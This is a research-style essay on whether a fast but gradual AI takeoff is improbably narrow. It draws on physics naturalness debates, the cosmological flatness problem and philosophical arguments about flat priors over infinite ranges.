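A power law fitted to such growth would have an exponent of 1 + 1/ln A, which is 1.14 when A is a thousand, 1.07 when it is a million and 1.007 when it is 10^60. The exponent drifts towards the threshold without any adjustment of a parameter. Suppose A starts at 1,024 and first doubles in a month. Twenty doublings then take 11.5 months and 200 take 32 months, both well within the original limits. For 200 doublings, any starting level from 2 to 2^125 would satisfy them. (Unlike a power law, this one changes its form with the units of A, so the starting level matters.)

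The range of growth laws that are faster than exponential but not singular can look wide or narrow, depending on the family used to describe them. If speed is proportional to A·(log A)^c, growth is exponential at c = 0, faster than exponential but not singular for 0 < c ≤ 1, and singular for c > 1. On the q scale, where speed is proportional to A^q, this whole middle range corresponds to the single point q = 1, because for large A these speeds exceed A but are smaller than any higher power of A. A probability density over q therefore gives the middle range zero probability, while a density over c could give it a great deal.

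This supports Ord's reply that the knife-edge claim depends mostly on the assumed form. But he still calls the middle zone narrow, and notes that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of it. He finds this intermediate growth much more likely once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes. Li and colleagues similarly prove that, in their model, any fixed delay before improvements strengthen research prevents a singularity.

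Even a pure power law can enter the model at different places. Suppose that ability equals R^a, where R is the research done so far, and that research accumulates at a rate proportional to ability. Ability then follows the growth equation with q = 2 − 1/a. It grows linearly if a is 1/2, quadratically if a is 2/3 and exponentially only if a is exactly 1. But a takeoff of less than ten years is compatible with moderately diminishing returns, where a is somewhat below 1, because the first window in the table, from 0.78 to 1.25 in q, corresponds to values of a from 0.82 to 1.34.

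The form of the returns matters more than the value of a. If ability is the logarithm of accumulated research, it eventually grows about as slowly as the logarithm of time. If each unit of research raises ability by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed amount, the exponent q rises from 1 to 2. That increase is about twice the width of the widest window in the first table.

### How self-improvement begins and ends

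*Modelling Continuous Progress*, a blog post from 2020, varies the onset of self-improvement. It starts from a model of Bostrom's in which people's outside effort makes AI grow exponentially, until the AI's own ability adds to that effort and growth becomes singular. In the notation used here, the post's model is roughly

dA/dt = A·(c + s·f(A)·A)

where c is the outside effort, s is the strength of self-improvement, and f(A) rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the AI becomes able to improve itself. A further parameter, d, sets the steepness of that curve. If d is infinite, self-improvement switches on all at once.

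Lower values of d make growth accelerate earlier and more smoothly. In one example with strong self-improvement, the post rescales time so that the initial doubling takes about 23 years, as it does for the world economy. With a sudden onset, two 23-year doublings are followed by one of about a year. With a gradual onset, the doublings take nine years, four years and about one year. The gradual run meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, even though the growth exponent in both runs tends towards 2, which is above every window in the first table.

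The post's author found this pattern with the second set of parameters they tried, and called the translation into economic growth "irresponsible". Two attempts are too few to estimate what share of the parameter space produces the pattern. In further simulations, the pattern required both a gradual onset and fairly strong self-improvement.

Growth laws can also change towards the end of a takeoff. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling. Suppose r starts at 2, the ceiling is 40 doublings away, the first doubling takes a month and the reduced exponent on labour is 0.3. Progress accelerates until r falls to 1 after 20 doublings, when a doubling takes about eight days, then slows. The first 33 doublings take 15 months, but the last two take 24 years. Whether this takeoff finishes within a ten-year limit therefore depends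 on the level of ability that marks its end.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, questions the power law for research labour, which implies that enough extra researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. As a counterexample, he says that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to follow others. He proposes that useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and combining their work.

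If that technology improves as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual explosion follows. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the rate of exponential growth without causing further acceleration. Past data that put r above 1 would then no longer establish that progress will accelerate, because they come from a period when Trammell thinks researchers were usually the scarcer input.

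Tadepalli replaces the single quantity A. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could outperform one of the world's best AI researchers, which he finds implausible. His model therefore has two feedback channels, the share of research tasks that AI can perform and the amount of research it produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. The takeoff window in such a model is a region in a space of several parameters, so it has no single width. It can be narrow in one direction and long in another, so calling it small requires a range for each parameter and a way to compare distances along different parameters.

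## What physicists mean when they call a parameter unnatural

Particle physicists and cosmologists have argued for decades about whether a small range implies a small probability. Some constants of nature seem to need very precise values to produce the world we observe. Many physicists call such values unnatural and take them as a sign that their theories are incomplete.

A physicist who calls a small parameter unnatural may mean that no symmetry keeps it small, that some measurable quantity is very sensitive to it, or that its value was improbable. Profumo (2026) argues in *What Naturalness Measures* that people often read a measure of this sensitivity as if it were a probability. The narrow-window argument needs a probability, so physics supports it only where physicists have justified one.

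### Small parameters that a symmetry protects

In lectures in 1979, the physicist Gerard 't Hooft proposed that a small parameter is acceptable if setting it to zero would add a symmetry to the theory. Physicists call such a parameter technically natural.

The standard example is the electron's mass. In quantum field theory, a particle's observed mass is the sum of a starting value and corrections from its interactions, and these corrections can be far larger than the observed mass. If the electron had no mass, its equations would have an extra symmetry that prevents interactions from giving it a mass. The corrections are therefore proportional to the mass, so a small mass stays small.

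The Higgs boson, a particle discovered in 2012, has no such protection. The corrections to the square of its mass are about as large as the square of the highest energy at which the theory still holds. That energy may be as high as the Planck scale, about 10^18 GeV, where physicists need a quantum theory of gravity. (Physicists use the GeV as a unit of both energy and mass.) The starting value would then have to cancel the corrections to about 32 decimal places to leave the observed mass of roughly 100 GeV.

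Profumo points out that 't Hooft's criterion gives no number and sets no threshold. It identifies small values that are safe from corrections, without implying that other small values are improbable. The philosopher Porter Williams defends a related expectation, that physics at low energies should not depend on the details of physics at much higher ones. Profumo accepts this for the Higgs boson, because theories of this type usually don't depend on such details. But like 't Hooft's criterion, this expectation concerns the structure of theories and assigns no probabilities.

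### Sensitivity

In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice popularised a numerical test. It gives the percentage change in a measurable quantity, O, for each percentage change in a parameter, x:

Δ = |∂ ln O / ∂ ln x|

If there are several parameters, the largest sensitivity counts. Suppose O = x − y, with x = 1,000 and y = 999. Raising x by 1% adds 10, so O rises from 1 to 11, an increase of 1,000%, and the sensitivity is 1,000. If y is 500, the same change raises O from 500 to 510, and the sensitivity is 2. The Higgs calculation also subtracts two nearly equal numbers, but they agree to about 32 digits.

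Barbieri and Giudice applied the test to supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that gives every known particle a partner. The partners' contributions cancel most of the corrections to the Higgs mass, but heavier partners leave a larger remainder, which requires another delicate cancellation. Barbieri and Giudice treated a sensitivity above 10 as unnatural and so obtained upper limits on the partners' masses.

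The result depends on the choice of parameters. Profumo gives the example of a dark-matter model with two particles of nearly equal mass. The sensitivity of the predicted amount of dark matter is about 48 if the parameters are the two masses, and about 1.3 if they are one mass and the percentage gap between the two. Both choices describe the same physics, but only the first gives a sensitivity above Barbieri and Giudice's limit.

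Profumo finds that all descriptions share the type of function that connects a parameter to the amount of dark matter. In the models he surveys, power laws have sensitivities up to about 5, single exponentials have 15 to 50, and steeper functions have 1,000 or more. Models in which the dark matter consists of black holes from the early universe occur in all three classes, so he rejects the common view that such black holes are fine-tuned as a group.

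He also claims that no well-behaved change of variable can move a model from one class to another. This seems too strong. If u = ln x, then x^n = e^(nu), so the same relationship is a power law in x and an exponential in u. This substitution meets his condition wherever x is above 1. To keep the classes apart, he needs a reason to treat x rather than u as the basic parameter.

### High sensitivity without low probability

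The proton's mass is about 1 GeV, which is tiny compared with the Planck scale. The mass depends on the energy at which the strong nuclear force becomes strong. The force strengthens only slowly as energy falls, so a small change in its strength at the Planck scale changes that energy a lot. *Measures of Fine Tuning* (Anderson and Castaño, 1995) calculates that the mass's sensitivity to this strength is above 100. But the mass would have been just as sensitive at any other value, so its sensitivity is not evidence that the actual value is unusual.

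*Evidence for the Multiverse in the Standard Model and Beyond* (Hall and Nomura, 2007) gives a more extreme example. If a quantity equals e^(−8π²/k) and k is about 0.1, the quantity is extremely small and its sensitivity to k is roughly 800. But every value of k near 0.1 gives an extremely small result, so k doesn't have to be chosen carefully to get one.

A value can also be improbable when the sensitivity is low. The axion is a hypothetical particle that might make up dark matter. In one scenario, its abundance is roughly proportional to the square of an angle in the early universe, so the sensitivity is about 2 whatever the angle. But some versions of the theory need an angle of about 0.003 radians, and if all angles were equally likely, the chance of one that small would be about one in a thousand.

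A near-perfect cancellation can be unlikely overall, yet more likely than a result in any other range of the same width. Wells (2018), in *Naturalness, Extra-Empirical Theory Assessments, and the Implications of Skepticism*, considers the difference x − y when x and y are independent and each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The difference has a triangular density with its peak at zero, so it falls within 0.001 of zero 0.2% of the time, but within 0.001 of 0.5 only 0.1% of the time.

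### Tuning measures based on probability

Anderson and Castaño derive a measure of tuning from an assumed probability density f(a) for a parameter a. An observable X depends on a with sensitivity c. If c is large, a 1% range of X corresponds to a much smaller percentage range of a. The probability that X lies within that 1% range is therefore proportional to a·f(a)/c.

High sensitivity lowers this probability, but if c is equally large everywhere, it lowers the probability of every value alike. Anderson and Castaño therefore divide c by an average taken over the possible values of a:

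γ = c / c̄

For the proton, γ is about 1 if the strength of the force at the Planck scale is of order one, whether the density is flat in that strength or inversely proportional to it. For a particle like the Higgs boson without supersymmetry, γ is still enormous, because most parameter values would give a heavy particle with an ordinary sensitivity. The two authors concede that the choice of f "necessarily introduces an element of arbitrariness".

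Hall and Nomura use probability more directly. They pick out a special value x̄, such as a Higgs mass of zero, and ask how much of the distribution lies between it and the observed value x_o:

P = |∫ f(x) dx from x̄ to x_o| / ∫ f(x) dx over the whole range

The naturalness probability is the chance that a parameter would fall at least as close to a special value as it does. With a flat distribution, it is the parameter's distance from the special value divided by the length of the range of possible values. Physicists estimate it at about 10^−32 for the Higgs boson and 10^−120 for the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space.

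The estimate for the Higgs boson assumes a distribution that is roughly flat in the square of the mass. Hall and Nomura note that a distribution flat in the logarithm would remove the problem, because 100 GeV would then be an ordinary value among many possible powers of ten. But they do not regard this as a free choice. In some theories the mass depends exponentially on the strength of a new force, so a roughly even spread of strengths produces masses spread over many powers of ten. This mechanism justifies the logarithmic distribution if one accepts the even spread of strengths.

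### Hossenfelder's objection and Wells's positions

Hossenfelder (2018) argues in *Screams for Explanation* that most claims of unnaturalness mention probability without defining a probability distribution. Physicists usually assume, often tacitly, that dimensionless parameters are spread fairly evenly over a range of about −1 to 1. Under that assumption, values near 1 in size are typical, and a difference as small as 10^−14 between two parameters is very surprising. But if the distribution had a width of 10^−14, such differences would be typical, so she concludes that the result depends on the distribution assumed.

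A physicist might reply that a distribution with such a tiny width is itself fine-tuned. Hossenfelder answers that this claim requires a probability distribution over probability distributions, and then another over those. The regress ends only when somebody declares one distribution better than the rest, and naturalness was supposed to eliminate that kind of arbitrary choice. We cannot settle the matter by observation, because we have only one set of laws of nature. She concludes that work on such ill-defined problems is a waste of time.

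She accepts arguments from fine-tuning where the distribution is known. Astronomers, for example, can say how unusual the solar system is because they have collected statistics on others. Her historical example of a wrongly assumed distribution is an objection to the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun. If it does, the stars should seem to shift over the year, and since nobody could see a shift, the stars had to be enormously far away. Critics calculated this correctly but found such distances unnatural because they wrongly assumed that stars should be about as far from the planets as the planets are from one another.

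Wells calls the view that fine-tuning has no bearing on plausibility the extreme anti-naturalness position, and he describes a drawback of it. Suppose experiments rule out 99% of the parameter values that a theory allows. Most physicists would say that the theory has become less plausible. But someone who rejects all distributions over parameters cannot say this, because the percentage of values ruled out affects plausibility only if there is a distribution over them. They have to consider the theory as plausible as before, as long as a single allowed value survives.

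Wells also rejects the extreme pro-naturalness position, which holds that correct theories are always natural and that high fine-tuning therefore always means low probability. He takes the moderate position that the true distribution is probably not radically different from flat over a region much larger than the fine-tuned one. If so, fine-tuned values are improbable in general, though some may occur by accident. Looking for a theory without the fine-tuning is then reasonable but may fail.

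Wells (2018), in *Finetuned Cancellations and Improbable Theories*, works this out for the difference x − y, again with x and y spread evenly. He adds the sensitivities to x and y to get a single number. The probability that it exceeds F is

P = 2 / (F + 1)

which is about 2% for F = 100 and 0.2% for F = 1,000. The answer does not depend on how far the range of x and y extends, as long as both start at zero and share the same upper limit. It does require choosing the target region in advance. Drawing a tiny box around a result after seeing it, and then marvelling that the result landed in the box, proves nothing.

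Wells argues that the exact distribution matters less when the fine-tuning is more extreme. If F is 10^32, the density in the fine-tuned region would have to be about 10^31 times the average to give that region a probability of 20%. Such a concentration would suggest an undiscovered principle. This is a good reply to the claim that we can say nothing without the exact distribution, but it is much less useful for larger regions. A region that covers a quarter of the range needs only twice the average density to reach a probability of 50%, and a density that high needs no deep explanation.

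### How naturalness arguments have fared

The clearest success is the charm quark. Certain reactions that change one type of quark into another are extremely rare, which implied that a constant in the theory was very small. In 1970 Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani explained this with a fourth quark whose contribution would nearly cancel the others. Experimenters found it in 1974. Hossenfelder knows of no other prediction based on naturalness. Physicists often cite two other examples, involving the electron and particles called pions, but these became naturalness arguments only after experimenters had found the particles that explain them.

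Naturalness also led many physicists to expect that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would find new particles besides the Higgs boson, such as the partners predicted by supersymmetry, but it has not found them. Wells reports that by 2018 physicists expected many of the partners to be heavier than about 1,500 GeV, though some combinations of lower masses remained possible. Hossenfelder concludes that the data have ruled out a technically natural explanation of the Higgs mass, unless it is more complicated than physicists had thought. She also lists the cosmological constant and the apparent absence of a certain asymmetry in the strong nuclear force as failures of naturalness.

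Profumo replies that the successes all came from arguments about symmetry and sensitivity in a specific theory. Those successes do not support reading a sensitivity number as a probability, so he agrees with Hossenfelder that this reading is ill-defined. But he thinks she goes too far in rejecting naturalness altogether, because the other versions of naturalness do not require a probability distribution.

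The record of naturalness arguments is too short to give a meaningful success rate. In the successful case, Glashow and his colleagues knew specifically which reactions were missing and could calculate how a fourth quark would suppress them.

### The flatness problem

Cosmology has a closer parallel to takeoff. In general relativity, the density of the universe determines whether space is curved. Let Ω be that density divided by the critical density, at which space is flat. In the simplest models, Ω = 1 is an unstable balance, which *Inflation and the Cosmic Microwave Background* compares to a pencil standing on its point. If Ω differs slightly from 1, the difference grows in proportion to time t while radiation dominates the universe, and to t^(2/3) while matter dominates.

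Observations put Ω close to 1 today. According to calculations in *Canonical measure and the flatness of a FRW universe*, it must then have been within about 10^−60 of 1 at the Planck time, the earliest moment physicists can hope to describe with known theories. Many cosmologists found this hard to believe without a special explanation. The most popular explanation is inflation, a brief early period of accelerating expansion that would have driven Ω towards 1.

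The figure of 10^−60 is the width of a range. It can be treated as a probability only if the probability density is roughly flat in Ω at the Planck time, and several cosmologists have rejected this assumption.

Evrard and Coles, in *Getting the Measure of the Flatness Problem*, look for a measure that expresses ignorance. They follow a principle of the physicist Edwin Jaynes, according to which a measure should not change under transformations that leave the laws unchanged. Their model contains two lengths: the scale of the universe, a, which grows, and a constant, χ, which depends on the amount of matter. The choice of ruler should make no difference to either, so the measure must be proportional to 1/(χa), which is flat in the logarithm of each. In terms of Ω and the expansion rate H, this becomes

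μ(H, Ω) ∝ 1 / (H·Ω·|Ω − 1|)

Near Ω = 1, the measure is flat in the logarithm of the distance from 1. Values between 10^−2 and 10^−1 from 1 have about as much weight as those between 10^−61 and 10^−60 from 1, and infinitely many such ranges lie even closer. As the universe expands, each range of Ω moves away from 1 but keeps its weight. An early value very near 1 is not surprising on this measure, and Evrard and Coles conclude that the classical model has no flatness problem. However, because the total weight is infinite, their measure does not by itself assign a probability to any range.

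A different approach comes from statistical mechanics, where physicists measure sets of possible states by a kind of volume that stays constant as the states evolve. In 1987 Gary Gibbons, Stephen Hawking and John Stewart constructed a similar measure for possible histories of the universe. Carroll and Tam (2010), in *Unitary Evolution and Cosmological Fine-Tuning*, apply it to perfectly uniform universes and find that it becomes infinite at zero curvature, so almost all such universes are flat. Changing only the measure, and not the data or Einstein's equations, therefore turns flatness from almost impossible to almost certain.

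Carroll and Tam still find that a smooth early universe is extremely special once they include the lumps that real universes contain. Of the histories that look realistic at a later stage, fewer than one in 10^(6.6 × 10^7) are smooth enough early on for inflation to happen. So the measure that removes one famous case of fine-tuning makes the smoothness of the early universe look much more fine-tuned. Carroll (2014), in *In What Sense Is the Early Universe Fine-Tuned?*, adds that such claims need a rule for grouping similar states, because every individual state has measure zero.

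Helbig (2011), in *Is there a flatness problem in classical cosmology?*, addresses the flatness problem without using a measure over initial conditions. In these models, every universe that contains matter and begins with a big bang starts arbitrarily close to Ω = 1, whatever value Ω has today. Helbig compares being surprised by this to watching a cannonball fall past the foot of the Leaning Tower of Pisa and marvelling that its speed was once finely tuned to zero.

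This leaves the question of why Ω is still near 1. Helbig answers it partly by considering how long a universe spends at different values of Ω. In a universe that will collapse, Ω rises to infinity at the moment of greatest expansion and then falls again, but it spends little time at very large values. If such a universe contains only matter, Ω is below 2 for 18% of the expansion phase, below 10 for 60% and below 100 for 87%, so finding it below 2 would be mildly lucky at worst. Helbig argues that among universes that expand forever, only finely tuned ones ever reach very large values of Ω. Very small values come so late that observers like us would probably no longer exist.

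In 2012, Joshua Schiffrin and Robert Wald criticised measures like that of Gibbons, Hawking and Stewart. In a box of gas, volume in the space of states is a good guide to probability because the gas has had time to settle into equilibrium. The universe has not reached equilibrium on cosmic scales, so this justification fails. The total measure is also infinite even for the simplest universes, and the probabilities depend strongly on the cutoff used to make it finite.

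A similar problem affects priors that are uniform in the logarithm of curvature. According to *Inflation after Planck* (2019), how strongly spatial flatness counts as evidence for inflation depends mostly on the smallest curvature the prior allows. Replacing a uniform prior with a logarithmic one therefore still requires a justification for that lower limit.

### What carries over to the growth exponent

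The threshold q = 1 resembles Ω = 1 because the effects of any deviation grow. If A improves by a factor M, the percentage growth rate changes by a factor of M^(q−1). But q needs far less precision than Ω. The growth rate stays within a factor of ten of its starting value if q is within 1/6 of the threshold for a millionfold improvement, or within 1/60 for an improvement by a factor of 10^60. In cosmology, a similar factor of 10^60 requires Ω to start within 10^−60 of 1, because the expansion multiplies the deviation itself, while the deviation of q stays constant and acts through an exponent.

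Wells's defence of naturalness therefore does little to support the narrow-window argument. He can neglect the details of the distribution because the regions he considers are extremely small. But the takeoff window for 20 doublings, starting at one a month, runs from 0.78 to 1.25, which is almost a quarter of the range from 0 to 2. A modest peak or dip in the probability density there would change whether the window counts as improbably narrow.

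His example of the difference x − y applies almost literally, since q − 1 = λ − β. If λ and β are independent and each is spread evenly between 0 and 1, q has a triangular density with its peak at the threshold. The window then has a probability of 41%, compared with 23% if q is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Nobody has shown that λ and β are spread this way, and β may well exceed 1. But an even spread over the inputs is no more arbitrary than an even spread over q, and it gives more probability to the values that are supposed to be special in the narrow-window argument.

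Sensitivity can also be calculated for takeoff parameters, with all the same ambiguities. At q = 1, a takeoff of 20 doublings has a sensitivity of 6.6 to q, below Barbieri and Giudice's limit of 10, while one of 200 doublings has a sensitivity of 69. If the parameter is q − 1 instead, both sensitivities are zero at the threshold. A sensitivity of 69 means that someone who had timed the takeoff and knew its other inputs could infer q very precisely, but none of these sensitivities is a probability.

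The growth equation has a formal counterpart to 't Hooft's criterion. Multiplying A by a constant leaves the equation unchanged, including the pace g, if and only if q = 1. In particle physics, however, a symmetry protects a parameter because the interactions that generate the corrections obey that symmetry. The growth equation's symmetry would protect q only if some feature of research or the economy enforced it.

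The measure of Gibbons, Hawking and Stewart has no obvious equivalent here, since it applies to the states of a system whose laws are known, and the exponent q is a constant in the law itself. The reasoning of Evrard and Coles transfers more easily. Using A² instead of A halves the distance between q and 1, so a measure that is unaffected by such choices must be proportional to 1/|q − 1|. Like theirs, this measure becomes infinite at the special value, here q = 1, and its total is infinite.

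The two debates also use improbability for different purposes. Cosmologists knew that Ω was near 1 and asked whether this needed explaining, while the narrow-window argument uses improbability to predict a value that nobody has measured well. Predicting today's Ω this way, from an even spread at the Planck time and without inflation, would have wrongly implied that the universe had collapsed or thinned out to almost nothing long ago. The comparison is complicated by the fact that observers need a long-lived universe. Cosmologists responded to the mismatch by changing the early dynamics or rejecting the even spread. No observed takeoff has yet given anyone a similar reason to correct an even spread over q.

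## Flat distributions over infinite ranges

No ordinary probability distribution is flat over an infinite range, so an even spread over q needs limits. The range from 0 to 2 is convenient, but the growth equation doesn't set those limits, because it has a solution for every value of q, positive or negative. Philosophers have debated the same problem about the constants of physics since 2001.

### The normalizability objection

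Life apparently requires some constants of nature, such as the strength of gravity, to lie in small ranges. Some philosophers infer that a universe with life was very improbable, and that a designer or a large collection of universes explains why such a universe exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* calls a theory fine-tuned if it fits observation only within a very narrow range of the parameter values it allows. But if a theory allows a parameter to take any positive value, every finite range is narrow by comparison.

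McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument*, concluded that narrowness then yields no probability at all. Their objection runs as follows:

1. Nothing known in advance favours one value of the constant over another, so intervals of equal length should have equal probabilities.
2. The constant could have been any positive number.
3. The probabilities of separate intervals add up to the probability of all of them together, even if there are infinitely many intervals.
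4. The intervals from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on cover every possible value, so their probabilities should add up to 1.
5. If each of them has the same positive probability, the total is infinite, and if each has probability zero, the total is zero.
6. No probability distribution therefore satisfies the first three premises.

The first premise applies the principle of indifference, and the third is called countable additivity. A flat density over an infinite range is improper, or not normalizable, because no scaling makes its total equal 1.

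Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005) make a similar objection in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*. A finite interval is a zero share of an infinite line, so the range that permits life has probability zero. This seems to make life impossible rather than merely improbable, as the argument intended. A defender of the argument could reply that events of probability zero do happen, as when a dart lands at some exact distance from the edge of a board. Colyvan and colleagues answer that every other finite interval also has probability zero, so the calculation gives no reason to single out the one that permits life. They add that Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, can never raise a probability of zero.

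### Coarse-tuning

Pruss (2003), in *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning*, illustrates a further consequence that McGrew and her co-authors pointed out. A flat distribution over all positive numbers gives probability zero to any finite range, however wide. Suppose a constant has the value 12.4. If life required it to lie between 8.0 and 20.2, that might look like a striking coincidence, but nobody would be impressed if life required only a value between one ten-billionth and ten billion. Under the flat distribution, if the narrow range is evidence for a designer, the enormous one is equally good evidence. McGrew and her co-authors consider such a coarse-tuning argument absurd, and reject the fine-tuning argument along with it.

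### Three flat distributions for takeoff

Suppose that λ is 1, so that r = 1/β. For 20 doublings that start at one a month, the takeoff window runs from q = 0.78 to q = 1.25, which corresponds to β from 0.75 to 1.22, or r from 0.82 to 1.33. The table compares this window with a wider one, from r = 0.01 to r = 100, under three flat distributions.

| Flat in | Range | Growth accelerates (r above 1) | r from 0.82 to 1.33 | r from 0.01 to 100 |
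|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | β from 0 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 10% |
| β | β from 0 to 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.00005% | 0.01% |
| r | r from 0 to 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.05% | 10% |
| r | r from 0 to 1 million | 99.9999% | 0.00005% | 0.01% |
| ln r | r from 1/1,000 to 1,000 | 50% | 3.5% | 67% |
| ln r | r from 1 in a million to 1 million | 50% | 1.8% | 33% |

If the distribution of β is flat from 0 to B, the probability of accelerating growth is 1/B, so a fizzle approaches certainty as B grows. If the distribution of r is flat from 0 to R instead, the probability of a fizzle is 1/R, so an explosion approaches certainty as R grows. A flat distribution over ln r makes the two outcomes equally likely, provided that its limits are symmetric about zero.

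Under all three distributions, the probability that r lies between any two fixed positive numbers tends to zero as the range grows. It falls slowly for the distribution that is flat in ln r, where the range has to extend from 10^−200 to 10^200 before the probability that r lies between 0.01 and 100 drops to 1%. In the limit, a gradual takeoff is improbable, but r is also unlikely to lie anywhere between 0.01 and 100, which is a wide window. Doubling cumulative research effort improves software by 0.7% when r is 0.01 and by a factor of 10^30 when r is 100.

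The even odds for ln r also depend on how the limits grow. If r ranges from 1/L to L², the probability of an explosion is two-thirds however large L becomes. *Fine-Tuning in the Context of Bayesian Theory Testing* (Barnes 2017) cites Edwin Jaynes, the physicist whose invariance principle Evrard and Coles used. Jaynes attributed many paradoxes of probability to taking an infinite limit without saying how it is approached, then asking a question whose answer depends on the approach. Whether takeoff will fizzle or explode is such a question if we know only that r is positive.

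### Accepting coarse-tuning

Pruss defends the coarse-tuning argument by imagining a warning that a bomb will explode somewhere in an infinite universe, with no region more likely than any other. He argues that people on Earth have nothing to fear, even though no positive number can be the probability of an explosion near them. The more space there is in which the bomb might explode, the less likely it is to explode near Earth, and making that space infinite can't make a nearby explosion more likely. Similarly, if a constant is unlikely to lie in some interval when its range ends at 1,000, it should be even less likely to lie there when its range has no end.

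To allow this reasoning, Pruss replaces countable additivity with finite additivity, which requires only that the probabilities of finitely many separate intervals add up. This permits a flat distribution over all positive numbers, which gives probability zero to every finite interval and probability 1 to the whole range. Pruss points out that probabilities already fail to add up over some infinite collections, since exact values each have probability zero but together have probability 1. People also have a practical reason to respect finite additivity, since otherwise they may accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Pruss thinks any argument for adding up infinitely many probabilities would also imply that the probabilities of exact values add up, which they do not.

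Finite additivity makes the narrow-window argument's conclusion coherent, but it also implies that some strange bets are worth taking. Pruss gives the example of staking $10,000 to win one dollar if a constant exceeds 10^100,000. Similarly, someone with a flat distribution over r should stake $10,000 to win a dollar if r exceeds a million, and someone with a flat distribution over β should stake $10,000 to win a dollar if r is less than one in a million.

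Pruss suggests that people may refuse his bet because they dislike risk or because they believe that the constant isn't so large. He concedes that if they have good grounds for that belief, finite ranges can have positive probabilities and the problem disappears. He doubts that they have such grounds in physics, since we have little reason to think that the constants of nature share an origin and so resemble one another. The grounds are better for AI research, because the estimates that Chan and colleagues average come from the kind of work that the research equation describes, and those estimates of λ and β are far below a million.

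Finite additivity causes more trouble when two parameters are uncertain. Suppose λ and β are independent, and each has a flat, finitely additive distribution over all positive numbers. Someone who learns λ, whatever its value, becomes certain that β is larger, because the numbers below λ form a finite interval, which has probability zero. They therefore expect a fizzle. If they learn β first, they become certain that λ is larger and expect an explosion, and they can predict both reactions before learning either value.

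This conflicts with a principle that Pruss uses to defend his view. In one of his games, a player first hears whether the bomb will explode within 10^100 miles, and then decides whether to bet against an explosion near Earth. The bet is good after either answer, so Pruss says it is also good before the player hears the answer. That principle is safe when there are only two possible answers. But if it also holds for the infinitely many possible values of λ, the forecaster should bet on a fizzle right away, and by the same reasoning about β, they should bet on an explosion.

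Pruss ends with a problem he can't resolve, which is how to choose the variable. Physicists could rewrite a law with a positive constant K in terms of C = e^(−K), which replaces K's infinite range with the range from 0 to 1. The same problem already arises for takeoff in the choice between β and r.

### Infinitesimal probabilities

Another way to keep a flat distribution is to use infinitesimals, numbers that are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, recommends this when nobody can defend limits on a parameter. Each interval of length one would then have the same infinitesimal probability, and shorter intervals would have proportionally less.

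Pruss credits Timothy McGrew with an argument that this approach is incompatible with countable additivity. Adding the probabilities of the intervals of length one gives i + i + i + ... Grouping them into intervals of length two gives 2i + 2i + 2i + ..., which is the same sum with every term doubled. The total probability would therefore equal twice itself, which is impossible if it is 1. Theories of infinitesimal probability avoid this by changing the rules for infinite sums.

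Infinitesimals restore a difference between fine and coarse tuning. If r has a flat distribution, the window from 0.01 to 100 is about 195 times as probable as the takeoff window. Fumagalli argues that fine and coarse tuning differ in degree, so nobody has to draw an exact line between them. However, the wider window still has a probability smaller than any ordinary fraction, such as one in a trillion. Infinitesimals also give no reason to prefer a flat distribution over r to one over β, or the reverse.

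Fumagalli points out that a fine-tuning argument requires only a comparison of two probabilities. If a life-permitting universe is much less probable by chance than under some other explanation, its existence supports that explanation, even if nobody can state either probability precisely. The narrow-window argument can't use this defence, because a forecast requires at least a rough value for the window's probability.

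### Restricting the range

A finite range would remove the difficulty. The philosopher John Leslie compared the physical constants to a fly in the middle of a large empty area. A bullet hitting the fly suggests that a marksman aimed at it, even if flies cover more distant areas. Leslie concluded that only the local area matters. Robin Collins, another philosopher, counts only the values for which we can tell whether life would be possible.

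Colyvan and colleagues object that Leslie has no independent way to choose the local area. If the area is small, the life-permitting range fills much of it, and if it is infinite, every finite range has probability zero. Leslie would have to fine-tune the area itself to get a probability that is small but positive.

The same is true for takeoff. If the distribution over r is flat between 0 and 2, the takeoff window has a probability of 26%. Raising the upper limit to 10 reduces this to 5%, and raising it to 100 reduces it to 0.5%. Collins's rule does not help us choose among these limits. It can restrict the range in physics because physicists can't work out what would happen if the constants were very different, but the growth equation is simple enough to solve for every value of r.

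Barnes looks for limits within physical theory. He restricts masses and energy densities to values below the Planck scale, the scale at which a simple combination of quantum mechanics and general relativity implies that a single particle would become a black hole. He then spreads probability evenly over the remaining range and finds that the chance of a life-permitting cosmological constant is about 10^−90.

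He also argues that the normalizability objection is a problem for much more than fine-tuning. To test a theory with free parameters, physicists calculate how probable it makes the data, averaging over the possible values of those parameters. Without a prior whose total is 1, this average is undefined, and the theory makes no predictions that data could contradict. Barnes concludes that a theory needs a justified prior of this kind to be testable. This is a good reason to want such a prior, but it doesn't show that a flat distribution up to the Planck scale is the right one.

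*Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?* (Díaz-Pachón, Hössjer and Marks, 2021) rejects limits of this kind. In their view, the point where a theory stops working is a fact about the theory, not a limit on the values a constant of nature could have had.

### Whether takeoff has a Planck scale

Even if Barnes is right about physics, the growth equation makes sense for every value of q. It fails at high levels of A whether q is 1.1 or 11, though it takes longer to fail when q is 1.1. Physical limits therefore restrict the levels of A at which the equation holds, but not the value of q.

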